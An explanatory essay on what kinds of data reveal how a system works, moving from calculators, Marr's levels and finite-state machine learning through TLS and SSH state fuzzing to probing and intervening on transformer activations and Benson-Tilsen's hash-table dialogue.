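# Which data to interpret when reverse-engineering a system: behaviour, raw internal states, or the system's own distinctions

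## Three kinds of data about a system, and what counts as understanding it

Reverse engineering means finding out how an existing system works without its design documents. Engineers do it to old software whose authors have left, to computer viruses, and to chips that may hide unauthorised circuits. Neuroscientists do something similar with brains. The usual definition dates from 1990 and comes from a committee of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. In the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*, the analyst identifies a system's components and their relations, then describes the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. IEEE's *Reverse engineering* lists three phases: collect whatever is observable, organise it into a model, and check the model against what the system does.

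An investigator can collect three kinds of data about a system. Behaviour is what the system outputs for given inputs. Raw internal state is the uninterpreted values of its physical or numerical parts at a given moment, such as memory bits, voltages or the firing of nerve cells. The system's own distinctions are the differences in internal state that other parts of the system respond to as it does its work.

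Someone can have data that only one phenomenon could have produced and still be unable to work out from the data the concepts that explain it. The AI-alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made this claim most directly in a 2024 dialogue about a program seen only through a computer's memory.

### A pocket calculator seen three ways

Someone presses the keys for 27 + 15 on a calculator and reads 42. The key presses and displayed digits are behaviour. An investigator who already knows numerals and arithmetic needs only a few minutes with them to conclude that the machine adds, but can't tell from them how it adds, because the keys and display look the same whether it computes in decimal or binary. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) observed that pocket calculators mostly compute directly in decimal, while general-purpose computers convert to binary and back.

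Timing is also behaviour, and it can reveal more than the outputs alone. On the Sinclair Scientific, a pocket calculator from 1974, the sine of 0.1 takes under a second and the sine of 1 takes about seven and a half. In *Reversing Sinclair's amazing 1974 calculator hack*, the engineer Ken Shirriff explains that the program starts with an arrow at angle zero and turns it by a thousandth of a radian at a time, which takes a hundred turns for 0.1 and a thousand for 1. The timings suggest a loop that runs longer for larger angles, but a great many loops would fit them. Shirriff identified this one by reading the program out of the chip.

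Voltages are harder to interpret. In Sharp's EL-8 calculator, which Shirriff describes in *Reverse-engineering an early calculator chip with four-phase logic*, the chips send each other decimal digits as four bits each, one bit per clock tick, in packets of 36 ticks. An oscilloscope on a wire between the chips shows only a voltage jumping between two levels. The investigator must already know that the bits come in groups of four and which tick starts a packet to read a digit from it.

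Even a cleanly recorded bit may have no fixed meaning. The Texas Instruments chip in *Simulating a TI calculator with crazy 11-bit opcodes*, also by Shirriff, has a single condition bit. Depending on which instruction has just run, it records a carry, a pressed key, a borrow, an equality or a zero. In the Sinclair Scientific, which runs on a reprogrammed chip of the same family, the code for the digit 5 means five inside a number and "minus" in the sign position. This code gives the right sign when two negative numbers are multiplied. The program adds the sign codes, 5 + 5 makes 10, and the carry drops off, leaving 0, the code for "plus".

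Digits and carries are good candidates for the calculator's own distinctions. The Texas Instruments chip holds numbers in three registers (small stores) of eleven decimal digits each and adds them column by column. For 27 + 15, it adds 7 and 5, keeps the 2 and passes a 1 to the next column, where 2 + 1 + 1 makes 4. Small variations in a wire's voltage don't affect this process, but adding or removing a carry changes the answer. An intervention, which means deliberately changing one part to see what else changes, would confirm that the carry matters. If the carry were blocked, 27 + 15 would come out as 32.

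An investigator who knows the digits and carries already has most of the explanation, but no instrument measures them directly. They consist entirely of voltages, and the investigator has to be told, or work out, which voltages to group together. The calculator may also have more than one such set of groupings. Its memory cells respond to single bits, its adder responds to digits, and the routine that places the decimal point responds to whole numbers with exponents. Researchers disagree about whether any one description should be called the system's own, and some have proposed formal criteria for deciding.

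A group of enthusiasts called Visual 6502 had dissolved a Sinclair chip's casing in acid and photographed the circuit. In the chip's permanent memory a transistor stands for a zero and a gap for a one, so the photograph contained the entire 320-instruction program and therefore determined the algorithm. But Shirriff needed outside knowledge to understand it. He knew trigonometry, and he knew the chip family well, having written a simulator for the Texas Instruments version, for which a patent supplied the full circuit diagram and program. The IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering has a separate term, design recovery, for reverse engineering that adds knowledge of the subject, outside information and reasoning to observations of the system.

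### Marr's levels sort explanations, not evidence

Marr's scheme is the best known for thinking about such systems. He studied vision but illustrated the scheme with a cash register. The most abstract level covers what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. The register adds prices, and addition is right because of rules that shoppers take for granted: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the total, paying for them in two piles does not affect it either, and returning an item cancels its price. The level of algorithm and representation covers how the machine writes numbers and what procedure it follows. The register uses decimal digits and adds them from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The level of physical implementation covers wires and transistors. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register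 on entirely different hardware.

These levels (problem, algorithm and hardware) do not correspond respectively to behaviour, the system's own distinctions and raw states. Marr's collaborator Tomaso Poggio recalled that the scheme began, in work with Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system, as cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. This moved the scheme from evidence to explanation, because behaviour is something an investigator records, while a computational account describes the problem the behaviour solves. Marr and Poggio counted four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, so the number three has no special standing.

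Marr's own practice shows that the kinds of data do not match his levels of analysis one to one. He and Poggio had devised two algorithms for recovering depth from the slightly different views of the two eyes. Behavioural evidence, from experiments on what people see, persuaded them that the brain uses something like the later algorithm and not the earlier one. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists behavioural methods under both the problem level and the algorithm level. Shirriff used his photograph of transistors, a physical record, mainly to establish an algorithm.

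Marr also held that investigators should start with the problem an algorithm solves, because people understand the algorithm more readily from that than from the hardware that runs it. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The shape of a feather makes sense once the investigator knows some aerodynamics. This is good advice if the investigator can tell what the problem is. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, consider a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols on its keys. Knowing that it adds would help greatly in finding its algorithm, but the investigator would first need some way to learn that it adds.

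Marr's answer was to use cues from the system's surroundings, and sometimes that works. Recordings showed that a circuit in the brainstem turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. Since position is the integral of velocity, theorists quickly concluded that the circuit integrates. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic that such cues would always be apparent. Marr's own cash register example gives their view some support. He called it a theorem that the shoppers' four rules define addition, which is not quite true. A register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would obey all four rules, but it would charge about 1.26 for two items priced at 1 each. Ruling it out requires another rule, such as that ten items at one price cost ten times that price.

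### What a program's text leaves out

The computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that software has these troubles too, even though its text is available and people wrote it. He held that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the text is secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person who has a theory can do certain things and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them.

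Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B was motivated, and it had the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, even though the structure already had facilities for the job and the documentation discussed them at length. Members of group A saw the problem at once and offered simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible under the additions but was no longer useful.

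In a second case, programmers who had worked for years on an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines diagnosed its faults from memory and the annotated program text. Groups running individual installations regularly got stuck, even though they had the documentation and full guidance.

Naur named three things that programmers who have the theory can do and documents cannot. They can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the real world, justify why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already handles. He concluded that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and that reviving it from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

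The cases support a weaker claim, that competent readers can miss a design that is in front of them. They come from Naur's own experience or that of people he knew, and include no controlled comparison. Naur also described revival as costly and likely to yield a theory different from the original, which is hard to reconcile with revival being strictly impossible. Shirriff's work on the Sinclair is a fair counterexample at small scale, since he can say what each part of the program does and why the designers chose it. But that program has 320 instructions, not 200,000 lines, and Shirriff still could not tell whether Sinclair's team had read about the rotation method, which Marvin Minsky published in 1972, or rediscovered it.

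Stuart Armstrong, who works on how to infer the preferences of people and machines, describes this gap using three kinds of access. With black-box access, an investigator can run a system on any input and watch the output. White-box access adds the internal algorithm, and labelled (or "structured") white-box access adds labels for what the parts do or mean. For the Sinclair, these would be the keys and display, the bare program, and the program with Shirriff's comments. Full access at one level gives full knowledge of that level only, because many algorithms produce the same behaviour and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm. Armstrong argues that preferring simple accounts helps a good deal in choosing the algorithm but cannot settle the labels, which need assumptions from outside. Labels also need not match the system's own distinctions, since a label may reflect a distinction that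 only the onlooker makes and that the system's other parts do not respond to.

### Prediction and understanding

A table listing the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries and predicts the calculator perfectly over that range. Someone using the table may not know about carrying, and can't use it to look up 1,000 + 1. Prediction is valuable, and poor predictions are a reason to doubt a model, but we need other tests for understanding.

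Repair is the test closest to Naur's concerns. The Sinclair gets logarithms badly wrong for numbers below 1, and Shirriff can explain why. The program adds the exponent where it should subtract it, and a few more instructions would have fixed this. Someone who has only a table can correct its entries only one at a time. Benson-Tilsen's dialogue supplies three more tests. One is rebuilding the system without the original to copy from, because a firm could duplicate a chip transistor by transistor without understanding any of it. Another is applying the idea elsewhere. For example, someone who understands carrying at ten can add minutes and seconds by carrying at sixty. Clive Sinclair and his programmer Nigel Searle passed a demanding version of this test. Texas Instruments' engineers had told them that a chip with barely enough room for four-function arithmetic could not do scientific functions,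 but within a few days they had it computing sines and logarithms.

The last test is whether you can explain the system briefly to someone. For addition, the rule "add each column from the right; if the total passes nine, keep the last digit and carry one" replaces the million-entry table and also covers every sum outside it.

People can pass these tests partially, and can pass one while failing another. Group B did end up with a working compiler. Someone who understands a system may still fail to predict what it does. The Sinclair takes one minute and 48 seconds to compute the angle whose cosine is 0.0005, and then displays 0. To predict that, a person who knew the rotation method perfectly would also need to know that the loop cannot handle negative numbers and stops only when its counter overflows.

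Artificial neural networks raise the same questions, because no programmer wrote the procedure they follow. A network consists of many simple arithmetic units, usually in layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, which then stay fixed while the network runs. For each input, the units compute numbers called activations. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, predicts the next piece of a text in this way. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers fully know the hardware and the sequence of matrix multiplications, but still struggle to say what procedure the billions of weights implement. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and activation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with the equivalent parts of a brain. For many leading models, however, Ku and colleagues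 note that outsiders have access only to behaviour. To find out whether the activations contain information about some variable, such as whether an addition requires a carry, researchers train a probe, a small model that takes activations as input and outputs the variable. A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the network responds to it. Researchers test for that response by intervention, altering the activations and checking whether the output changes to match.

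## A machine known only by its inputs and outputs

In the 1950s, mathematicians worked out how much black-box access can reveal about the inside of one simple kind of system, the finite-state machine.

A finite-state machine has a finite set of internal states and starts in one of them. Its current state and the next input determine its next state, and each state has an output. In the simplest version, which Rabin and Scott used in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, the only outputs are yes and no.

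Suppose a machine receives 0s and 1s and answers yes whenever the number of 1s so far is even. It can do this with two states: Even, where it answers yes, and Odd, where it answers no. It starts in Even. Each 1 switches the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1 it passes through Odd, Odd, Even and Odd, so its last answer is no.

### The fewest states a behaviour allows

This machine is in the same state after the input 1 as after the input 111. It can use one state for both because any later input leads to the same answer in either case. John Myhill and Anil Nerode built a general theory on this observation in the late 1950s. Two input histories are equivalent if every possible continuation, including no continuation, leads to the same answer after both. If any continuation leads to different answers, any machine with this behaviour must be in different states after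 the two histories, since from a single state the same continuation would always lead to the same answer.

The smallest machine that reproduces the behaviour has one state for each class of equivalent histories. A machine with fewer states would have to put two inequivalent histories in the same state. The classes themselves can serve as the states, because a history's class and the next input determine the class of the longer history.

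The machine's current answer may not be enough to show which class a history belongs to. For example, suppose an alarm answers no until it has received two 1s, and yes from then on. It answers no both at the start and after a single 1, but the next 1 changes the answer to yes only if it has already received one. The alarm therefore needs three states (no 1s, one 1, and two or more), although it has only two answers.

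Some tasks have infinitely many classes, so no finite-state machine can do them. For example, to check whether a sequence contains as many 0s as 1s, a machine must distinguish 1, 11, 111 and every longer run of 1s, because each run needs a different number of 0s to balance it.

### What behaviour leaves open

The even-number machine could also have four states, numbered 0 to 3. Each 1 moves it to the next state, and from 3 it returns to 0. States 0 and 2 output yes, and states 1 and 3 output no. From outside, nobody can tell it from the two-state version. Edward Moore showed in 1956 that experiments on inputs and outputs can identify a machine only up to redundant states of this kind.

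The redundancy matters to anyone who has to repair the machine. If a fault makes state 2 answer no, the four-state machine will start to report multiples of four, which the two-state account can't explain. The four-state machine also goes from state 0 to state 1 but from state 2 to state 3. By the definition used so far, the difference between states 0 and 2 is one of the system's own distinctions, though it never affects the output. Behaviour therefore shows the distinctions that every implementation must make, but a particular implementation may make more.

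*Inexhaustible uncertainty* recounts another of Moore's results. Because testing changes a machine's state, for some machines no single run can always reveal the starting state, even though some test can tell any two states apart. Suppose that states A, B and C display 0 and state D displays 1. The left button takes A and C to D, and B to A. The right button takes A and B to C, and C to D. Pressing left first identifies B but sends A and C to the same state, so later presses can't tell them apart. Pressing right first identifies C but does the same to A and B. A single run therefore can never establish that the machine started in A. If the machine can be reset to its starting state, the investigator can identify that state by trying both buttons.

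### Learning the machine by asking questions

If a reset is available, an investigator can recover the smallest machine systematically. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) describes a learner that can make two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner submits an input sequence and receives the machine's answer. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a sequence on which it is wrong. Angluin's algorithm, L\*, always finds the right machine.

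The learner keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, and fills in the machine's answers. Histories with identical rows provisionally count as one state. For the even-number machine, the table begins with only the empty history and the empty continuation, and the answer is yes. The learner then tries each one-step extension, and gets yes for 0 and no for 1. The only history in the table has a yes, so the proposed machine would have no state to move to on a 1. The learner therefore adds 1 as a history and tries its extensions, getting no for 10 and yes for 11. Now every extension matches a history already in the table, since 0 and 11 match the empty history and 10 matches 1. The learner proposes a two-state machine that switches state on a 1 and stays in the same state on a 0, and the teacher confirms it. The whole process takes five membership queries and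 one equivalence query.

The alarm takes more steps to learn. The empty history, 0 and 1 all give no, so the learner proposes a one-state machine that always answers no. The teacher replies that 11 gives yes. The learner adds 1 and 11 as histories. The empty history and 1 have identical rows, but a further 1 gives no after the empty history and yes after 1, so the learner adds "then 1" as a column to separate them.

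| History | Then nothing | Then 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | no | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 11 | yes | yes |

The table has three different rows, so the learner proposes a machine with three states, which the teacher confirms after a total of eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries. The new column is the kind of continuation that Myhill and Nerode's definition requires. In the pseudocode of *Learning Automata* (2024), the learner repeats these two repairs, adding histories and continuations, until the table needs neither.

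### Network protocols learned from outside

Real systems come without a teacher to confirm a proposed machine, so investigators run a large batch of tests and hope that any error shows up. In 2015 de Ruiter and Poll, in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, tested nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, this way. They used a modified L\* whose inputs were whole protocol messages. Their tests would catch every error if the real machine had at most two more states than the proposed one.

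The learner needed 1,370 membership queries, 5,613 test queries and 45 minutes to model the server in GnuTLS 3.3.8, a widely used library. The model had 12 states, more than the handshake (the opening exchange of messages) should require. The extra states formed a second copy of the handshake. A client entered this copy by sending a heartbeat request, a message meant to keep a connection alive, before the handshake was over. Everything then seemed to proceed normally until the last step, which failed.

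Guided by the learned machine, de Ruiter and Poll found the cause in the source code. The server saved the handshake messages in a buffer to check them for tampering at the end, but a heartbeat request emptied the buffer. After the developers fixed this, the learned machine had seven states. De Ruiter and Poll found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations. One was a Java library that accepted unencrypted data if the client left out a single message.

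Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, applied a later algorithm of the same family to SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote servers. They tested whether ten servers followed a rule that bans unnecessary messages during the handshake, and seven broke it. Learning OpenSSH, which complied, took 8,906 queries and produced a machine with nine states. The worst violation was in the SSH server of the Erlang programming platform. When the client sent a forbidden request to open a channel, the server gave no immediate reply, but the learned machine moved to a new state, which meant that the request had changed what the server would do later. A request to close the channel moved the machine back. Following this up by hand, Bäumer and colleagues found that anyone could make the server run commands without logging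 in.

This work requires no source code, but it does require detailed knowledge of the protocol. A separate program, the test harness, has to translate the learner's symbols into correctly encrypted messages for the server, and a fault in the harness causes errors in the learned machine. De Ruiter and Poll's harness lost synchronisation with OpenSSL, another TLS library, when it sent two opening messages in a row, so they recorded a dead end where the server was still working. McMahon Stone, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn*, corrected this by observing the server's memory as well as its replies.

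Observing memory also helps to find behaviour that appears only after many repeated messages. De Ruiter and Poll acknowledged that they would miss a backdoor that opens when a client sends one message a hundred times. McMahon Stone and colleagues built a toy protocol with a backdoor that opens after about a dozen identical messages in a row. Their tool found it in 149 queries and just over a minute because it tracked how memory changed with each message, while a learner restricted to behaviour had not finished after three days. On one version of OpenSSL, the tool needed 488 queries instead of 5,819. It found 19 distinct states in memory, of which only 12 could be told apart by inputs and outputs, so working software contains Moore's redundancy too.

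Investigators are in a weaker position when they have only recordings and cannot choose the inputs. Foster (2020) points out in *Reverse Engineering Systems to Identify Flaws and Understand Behaviour* that models inferred from recorded traces often cannot represent how the data in a message affects what the system does next.

### A network that gives taxi directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned the Myhill-Nerode idea into a test for trained networks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The right answers come from a finite-state machine in which each state pairs the taxi's current intersection, one of 4,580, with its destination.

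The networks did well by the usual measures. Nearly all their top-ranked turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. But Vafa and colleagues showed that legal next moves are weak evidence. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks any column will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

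They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different states, it should allow some continuations after only one of them. A network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 for treating equivalent routes alike, and recognised only 20% of the continuations that tell different states apart. A network trained on random walks recognised nearly all of those continuations, but scored only 0.50 on equivalent routes.

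Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map stayed much closer to Manhattan, so occasional slips could not explain the distortions. They also tested detours by replacing three quarters of the network's choices with random legal turns, and the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 74%. They concluded that the network had no coherent map, and reported similar incoherence in a network trained on championship Othello games.

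Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the activations at one layer that the taxi was there. To check whether the network used this information, they altered the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials. It did so in 8% of trials when they inserted a randomly chosen intersection instead, and never when they left the activations unaltered.

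They traced the illegal turns to trouble keeping track of position. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. When a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, which rarely happens in training, the pattern for the true position weakens and another can override it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else.

Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of equivalent routes from Vafa and colleagues' test. In every pair, the activations encoded the same intersection for both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed. The failures came later, as the rides grew longer and harder. Artificially strengthening the pattern for the correct position raised the score from 0.52 to 0.69.

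Vafa and colleagues' scores still describe behaviour accurately. They defined recovering the map by the sequences a network will produce, and this network fails by that definition. But the scores do not establish their further claim that the map itself is incoherent, because a network with a good map and poor tracking can make the same wrong turns. In networks trained on shortest routes, however, the internal states also seem to represent the map poorly. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one such network and 17.1% in another whose routes included some variation. Training objectives matter too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a score of 0.71 on equivalent routes for a network that also learned to predict its own next internal state.

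### Calculating the distinctions first

When researchers know what process generated a network's training data, they can calculate which histories a perfect predictor must distinguish, then look for those distinctions in the network's activations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes this approach as complementary to inferring a network's model of the world from its behaviour.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this for hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states according to fixed probabilities and emit a symbol at each step. One of their examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins partway through can only assign a probability to each of the three positions in the cycle. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state. The observer updates it after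 each digit by ruling out positions that could not have produced the digit, giving more weight to those likely to have produced it, and moving each probability to the next position in the cycle.

If the observer has seen 0 and then 1, only one position fits, and the next digit must be the random one. After 1 and then 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both histories therefore give even odds for the next digit, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a one in four chance of being 0 in the second. A perfect predictor has to keep the two histories apart even though its next prediction is the same, just as the alarm must record its first 1.

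Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and fitted a linear map from the activations to the calculated belief states. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional activations showed the same fractal. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

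A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The network still represented these states differently, though Shai and colleagues found the full arrangement only when they combined activations from all its layers. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions.

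The theory specifies which distinctions a perfect predictor needs, but not how a network encodes them. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Their own networks were tiny, the processes had only three to five hidden states, and they did not test whether the networks used the beliefs to make predictions.

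Later work has addressed much of this. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a network was trained on ordinary-looking text whose style depended on a hidden variable with eight states. Its activations contained a noisier version of the beliefs that an ideal observer would hold. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting a suitable belief into the part of the activations that the probes had identified left predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse.

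The models' outputs showed little sign of this. Across the families of processes, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five symbols, so an investigator who saw only its predictions could reasonably have concluded that it used such a rule. For most of the processes, Balcells and colleagues could make better predictions from a model's activations than the model itself made.

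## A hash table seen only through a computer's memory

In Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's dialogue of April 2024, investigators exploring the ruins of an alien civilisation find a working computer. They can see inside it but don't know what it is for. Its memory cells, tiny capacitors that either hold a charge or don't, switch in complex, structured patterns. The problem is how to work out what program is running.

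The two speakers are Red, who mostly argues the author's case, and Blue, who questions it. Red first imagines someone trying to learn how operating systems work from an ordinary computer. The learner can't use the keyboard, look at the screen or read any files, and gets only noisy readings of a changing selection of memory cells. Red thinks the task would be very hard even with access to all of the memory and the processor. To simplify it, Red replaces the operating system with a program that uses one idea, a hash table. The investigator, called Green, has never heard of hash tables or anything much like them.

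### How a hash table works

A hash table is a data structure, a way of laying out data in memory so that a program can find and change it efficiently. Suppose a program has to keep track of which customer numbers it has already processed. If it stored them in a list, it might have to read the whole list to check for one number. With a hash table, the program uses the number itself, called the key, to calculate where to store it. To look for the key later, it repeats the calculation and checks that place.

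Take a table with eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and this rule, called a hash function:

slot = (m × key mod 17) mod 8

Here "mod" means the remainder after division, and m is a fixed number that the programmer or the computer has chosen. With m = 1, key 3 goes into slot 3. Key 11 also starts at slot 3, because 11 divided by 8 leaves 3. Two keys with the same starting slot collide, and this program puts the later one in the next free slot, so 11 goes into slot 4. Key 20 also starts at slot 3, because 20 divided by 17 leaves 3, and it goes into slot 5.

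To find 20 again, the program calculates 3 and reads slots 3, 4 and 5. If it looks for 28, which is not in the table but also gives 3, it reads the same slots and then slot 6. That slot is empty, so the program can stop. If 28 were in the table, it would be in slot 6 or one of the three slots before it. The method stays fast in very large tables. According to *Hashing* (Knuth, 1998), finding a stored key takes fewer than two looks on average if the table is less than two-thirds full.

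With m = 3, the same keys inserted in the same order land in different slots. Key 3 gives 9, which puts it in slot 1. Key 11 gives 33, which leaves a remainder of 16 and then 0, so it goes into slot 0. Key 20 gives 60, which leaves 9 and then 1, but slot 1 is full, so it goes into slot 2.

| Slot | Contents with m = 1 | Contents with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | 11 |
| 1 | empty | 3 |
| 2 | empty | 20 |
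| 3 | 3 | empty |
| 4 | 11 | empty |
| 5 | 20 | empty |
| 6 | empty | empty |
| 7 | empty | empty |

The two tables hold the same data and give the same answer to every query, but no slot is full in both. The multipliers from 1 to 16 produce fifteen different layouts for these three keys. Only 1 and 15 produce the same layout, so even an expert who knew the formula could not tell from the middle column which of those two the program was using. The layout also depends on the order of insertion. With m = 1, inserting 20 first and 3 last would swap their positions. If the program doubled the table to sixteen slots, it would have to recalculate every position, and 11 would move to slot 11 and 20 to slot 4.

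Benson-Tilsen mentions other sources of variation. A computer may put the table in a different region of memory each time it builds it. Some programming languages, including Python, can randomly change the hash function each time a program starts.

The search procedure checks whether a slot is empty and whether it holds the wanted key. These are among the system's own distinctions, and they are the same for both values of m. But a search can leave the table unchanged. Someone who sees only cells switching will see keys being added but may see no sign of the searches, which are the reason for having a hash table.

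### Why complete data may not suggest the idea

Suppose Green has a perfect recording of every memory cell. Benson-Tilsen accepts that an ideal reasoner might be able to identify the program from such data by comparing every possible program with the recording. But Green can test only the ideas that Green thinks of. The recording could confirm that the program calculates a key's location from the key itself, but only after someone had thought of that possibility.

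The dialogue's first moral is therefore that the kind of data matters, even when the data are complete. Red gives the example of a calculator. Someone could simulate its physics accurately enough to predict the effect of any intervention and still lack the concept of addition, although Red admits that they would need addition to write the simulation. Tools such as Laika, which Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues describe in *Digging For Data Structures*, can find data structures in memory, but the people who built these tools already knew what data structures were.

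Blue suggests looking for correlations between cells, simulating various programs to see which produce similar patterns, and matching memory activity to the currents in outside wires. Red replies that all of these try to get the idea from the data. Green would keep an idea only if it soon improved predictions of the memory. Red thinks this rule can make the right idea harder to find.

The small table shows how that could happen. If Green recorded it under all sixteen multipliers, key 20 would be in the slot right after key 3 in twelve of them, counting slot 0 as the one after slot 7. To someone who knows about hashing, this suggests that the two keys start from the same slot whatever the multiplier, so their difference, 17, is probably a number in the formula. Green, who doesn't know about hashing, could record that 20 tends to follow 3, then look for other pairs. Each new pair would improve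 the predictions, and Green might end up with a long list of pairs. Green would drop a vague thought such as "perhaps this layout makes something quick to find", because it wouldn't help predict any particular cell.

The same data could also help. In all four exceptions, key 11 is already in the slot after key 3. If Green asked why that matters, the answer would be close to the idea of a collision. Red claims only that this kind of investigation is slow, and says it would work in the very long run, just as someone who studied football in enough detail would eventually need quantum mechanics.

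Red contrasts Green with Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century physicist who studied electricity and magnetism. Faraday could move magnets and wires, see what happened and become familiar with the forces before anyone had equations for them. The equations were hidden in what he saw, but much less thoroughly than a hash table is hidden in memory. A magnet's pull changes smoothly with distance, but in the table with m = 3, the neighbouring keys 3, 4, 5 and 6 have starting slots 1, 4, 7 and 1. Programmers choose hash functions that scatter keys because this reduces collisions.

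Faraday could also intervene, while Green mostly watches. Benson-Tilsen calls the ban on normal use artificial and says that anyone who can use the keyboard and screen should. But when a reader proposed giving the machine simple operations and looking for matching patterns in memory, he called it a bad strategy for understanding the core of how minds work. It would be a fairly good strategy for the hash table. Green could put one key at a time into an empty table and discover that the starting slots repeat every seventeen keys. This would reveal most of the formula, but Green would still have to work out its purpose.

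### Learning by building computers

Red wants advice that would speed Green up without explaining hash tables. The advice must also work for the alien computer, whose data structure no human knows. Blue suggests borrowing other people's ideas, practising on easier problems and taking performance-enhancing drugs. Red then offers an odd hint, that nobody ever deciphers the alien computer but people in the year 3000 call its data structure "J-trees".

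Blue eventually realises that if people have a name for J-trees, they must have invented them independently, probably while working with computers. Green should therefore set the recordings aside for a while and program a computer to do something demanding, such as running a large business. A program that handles many records needs a fast way to find them, so Green may well invent a hash table, and could then recognise one in the alien memory.

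Benson-Tilsen generalises this in the dialogue's second moral, arguing that much of what there is to understand about a machine or a mind is logical or mathematical. People can learn it elsewhere, without getting through the casing or skull that seems to be in the way. For example, someone who learns addition for another purpose understands much of what a calculator does without opening it.

The advice to "do hard things" gives Green almost no guidance. At the other extreme, Blue suggests applying a slow calculation to a long list with many repeats, without doing the same calculation twice. Red calls this "pretty cheaty", since it gives away much of the answer, and prefers something in between. But only someone who already knows about hash tables can tell that Blue's task is the right one. Nobody could choose an equally helpful task for J-trees, so investigators of the alien machine would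 have only the vaguer advice.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can reinvent standard algorithms from tasks that call for them. They trained three models to stop recalling a particular algorithm, then gave them programming problems that required an equally efficient one. They did this for twenty algorithms, giving each model 128 attempts at each level of help. For nine of the twenty, no model ever succeeded without hints. One of the nine uses a single counter to find the item that makes up more than half of a list. It takes a minute to explain, and one model succeeded every time when given step-by-step hints.

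A suitable task was therefore enough for some ideas but not for others, even though the models were told how fast the solution had to be, which is more help than Red's middling advice. The models were small, with 4 to 12 billion weights, so their failures are weak evidence about what larger models or people could do. The training may also have left some knowledge of the algorithms intact, or damaged related abilities. Severe damage seems unlikely, because the best of the three models averaged 35% success without hints and 73% with step-by-step hints.

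Blue also points out that Green could complete the task by automated search, for instance by training a network until it ran the business well. The resulting program might contain a hash table without Green knowing. Red agrees, and says the advice assumes Green has some "taste" for judging whether an idea is satisfactory. So Green needs both the task and a desire to understand the solution.

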